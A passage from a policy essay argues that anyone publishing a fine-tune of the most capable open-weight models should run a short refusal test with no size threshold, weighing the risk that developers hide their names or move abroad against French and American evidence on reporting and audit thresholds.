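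### Avoidance as an argument for exemption

The risk that commercial fine-tuners will move abroad or hide their names is a weak reason to drop a cheap refusal test. Opponents of duties for small developers can find some support for this concern in the French case, where a cost of a few thousand euros, about the price of a refusal test, was enough to produce widespread false reporting. But French firms lost nothing by reporting a false figure, whereas a commercial fine-tuner that hid its name would lose its paying customers.

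The argument is stronger for unpaid individuals, who can change an account name in a minute. A legal duty to test would mostly burden the honest ones, so it is better for the host to do the testing.

Avoidance should matter more for expensive duties that start at a sharp threshold, such as yearly audits. The American figures suggest that most companies near a threshold don't change their business to stay below it, and a few missed audits are tolerable. Missing even a few tests of very dangerous models would not be tolerable, because one published copy is enough to do the damage. Legislators should therefore require everyone who publishes a fine-tune of the most capable open-weight models to run the short test, with no size threshold.
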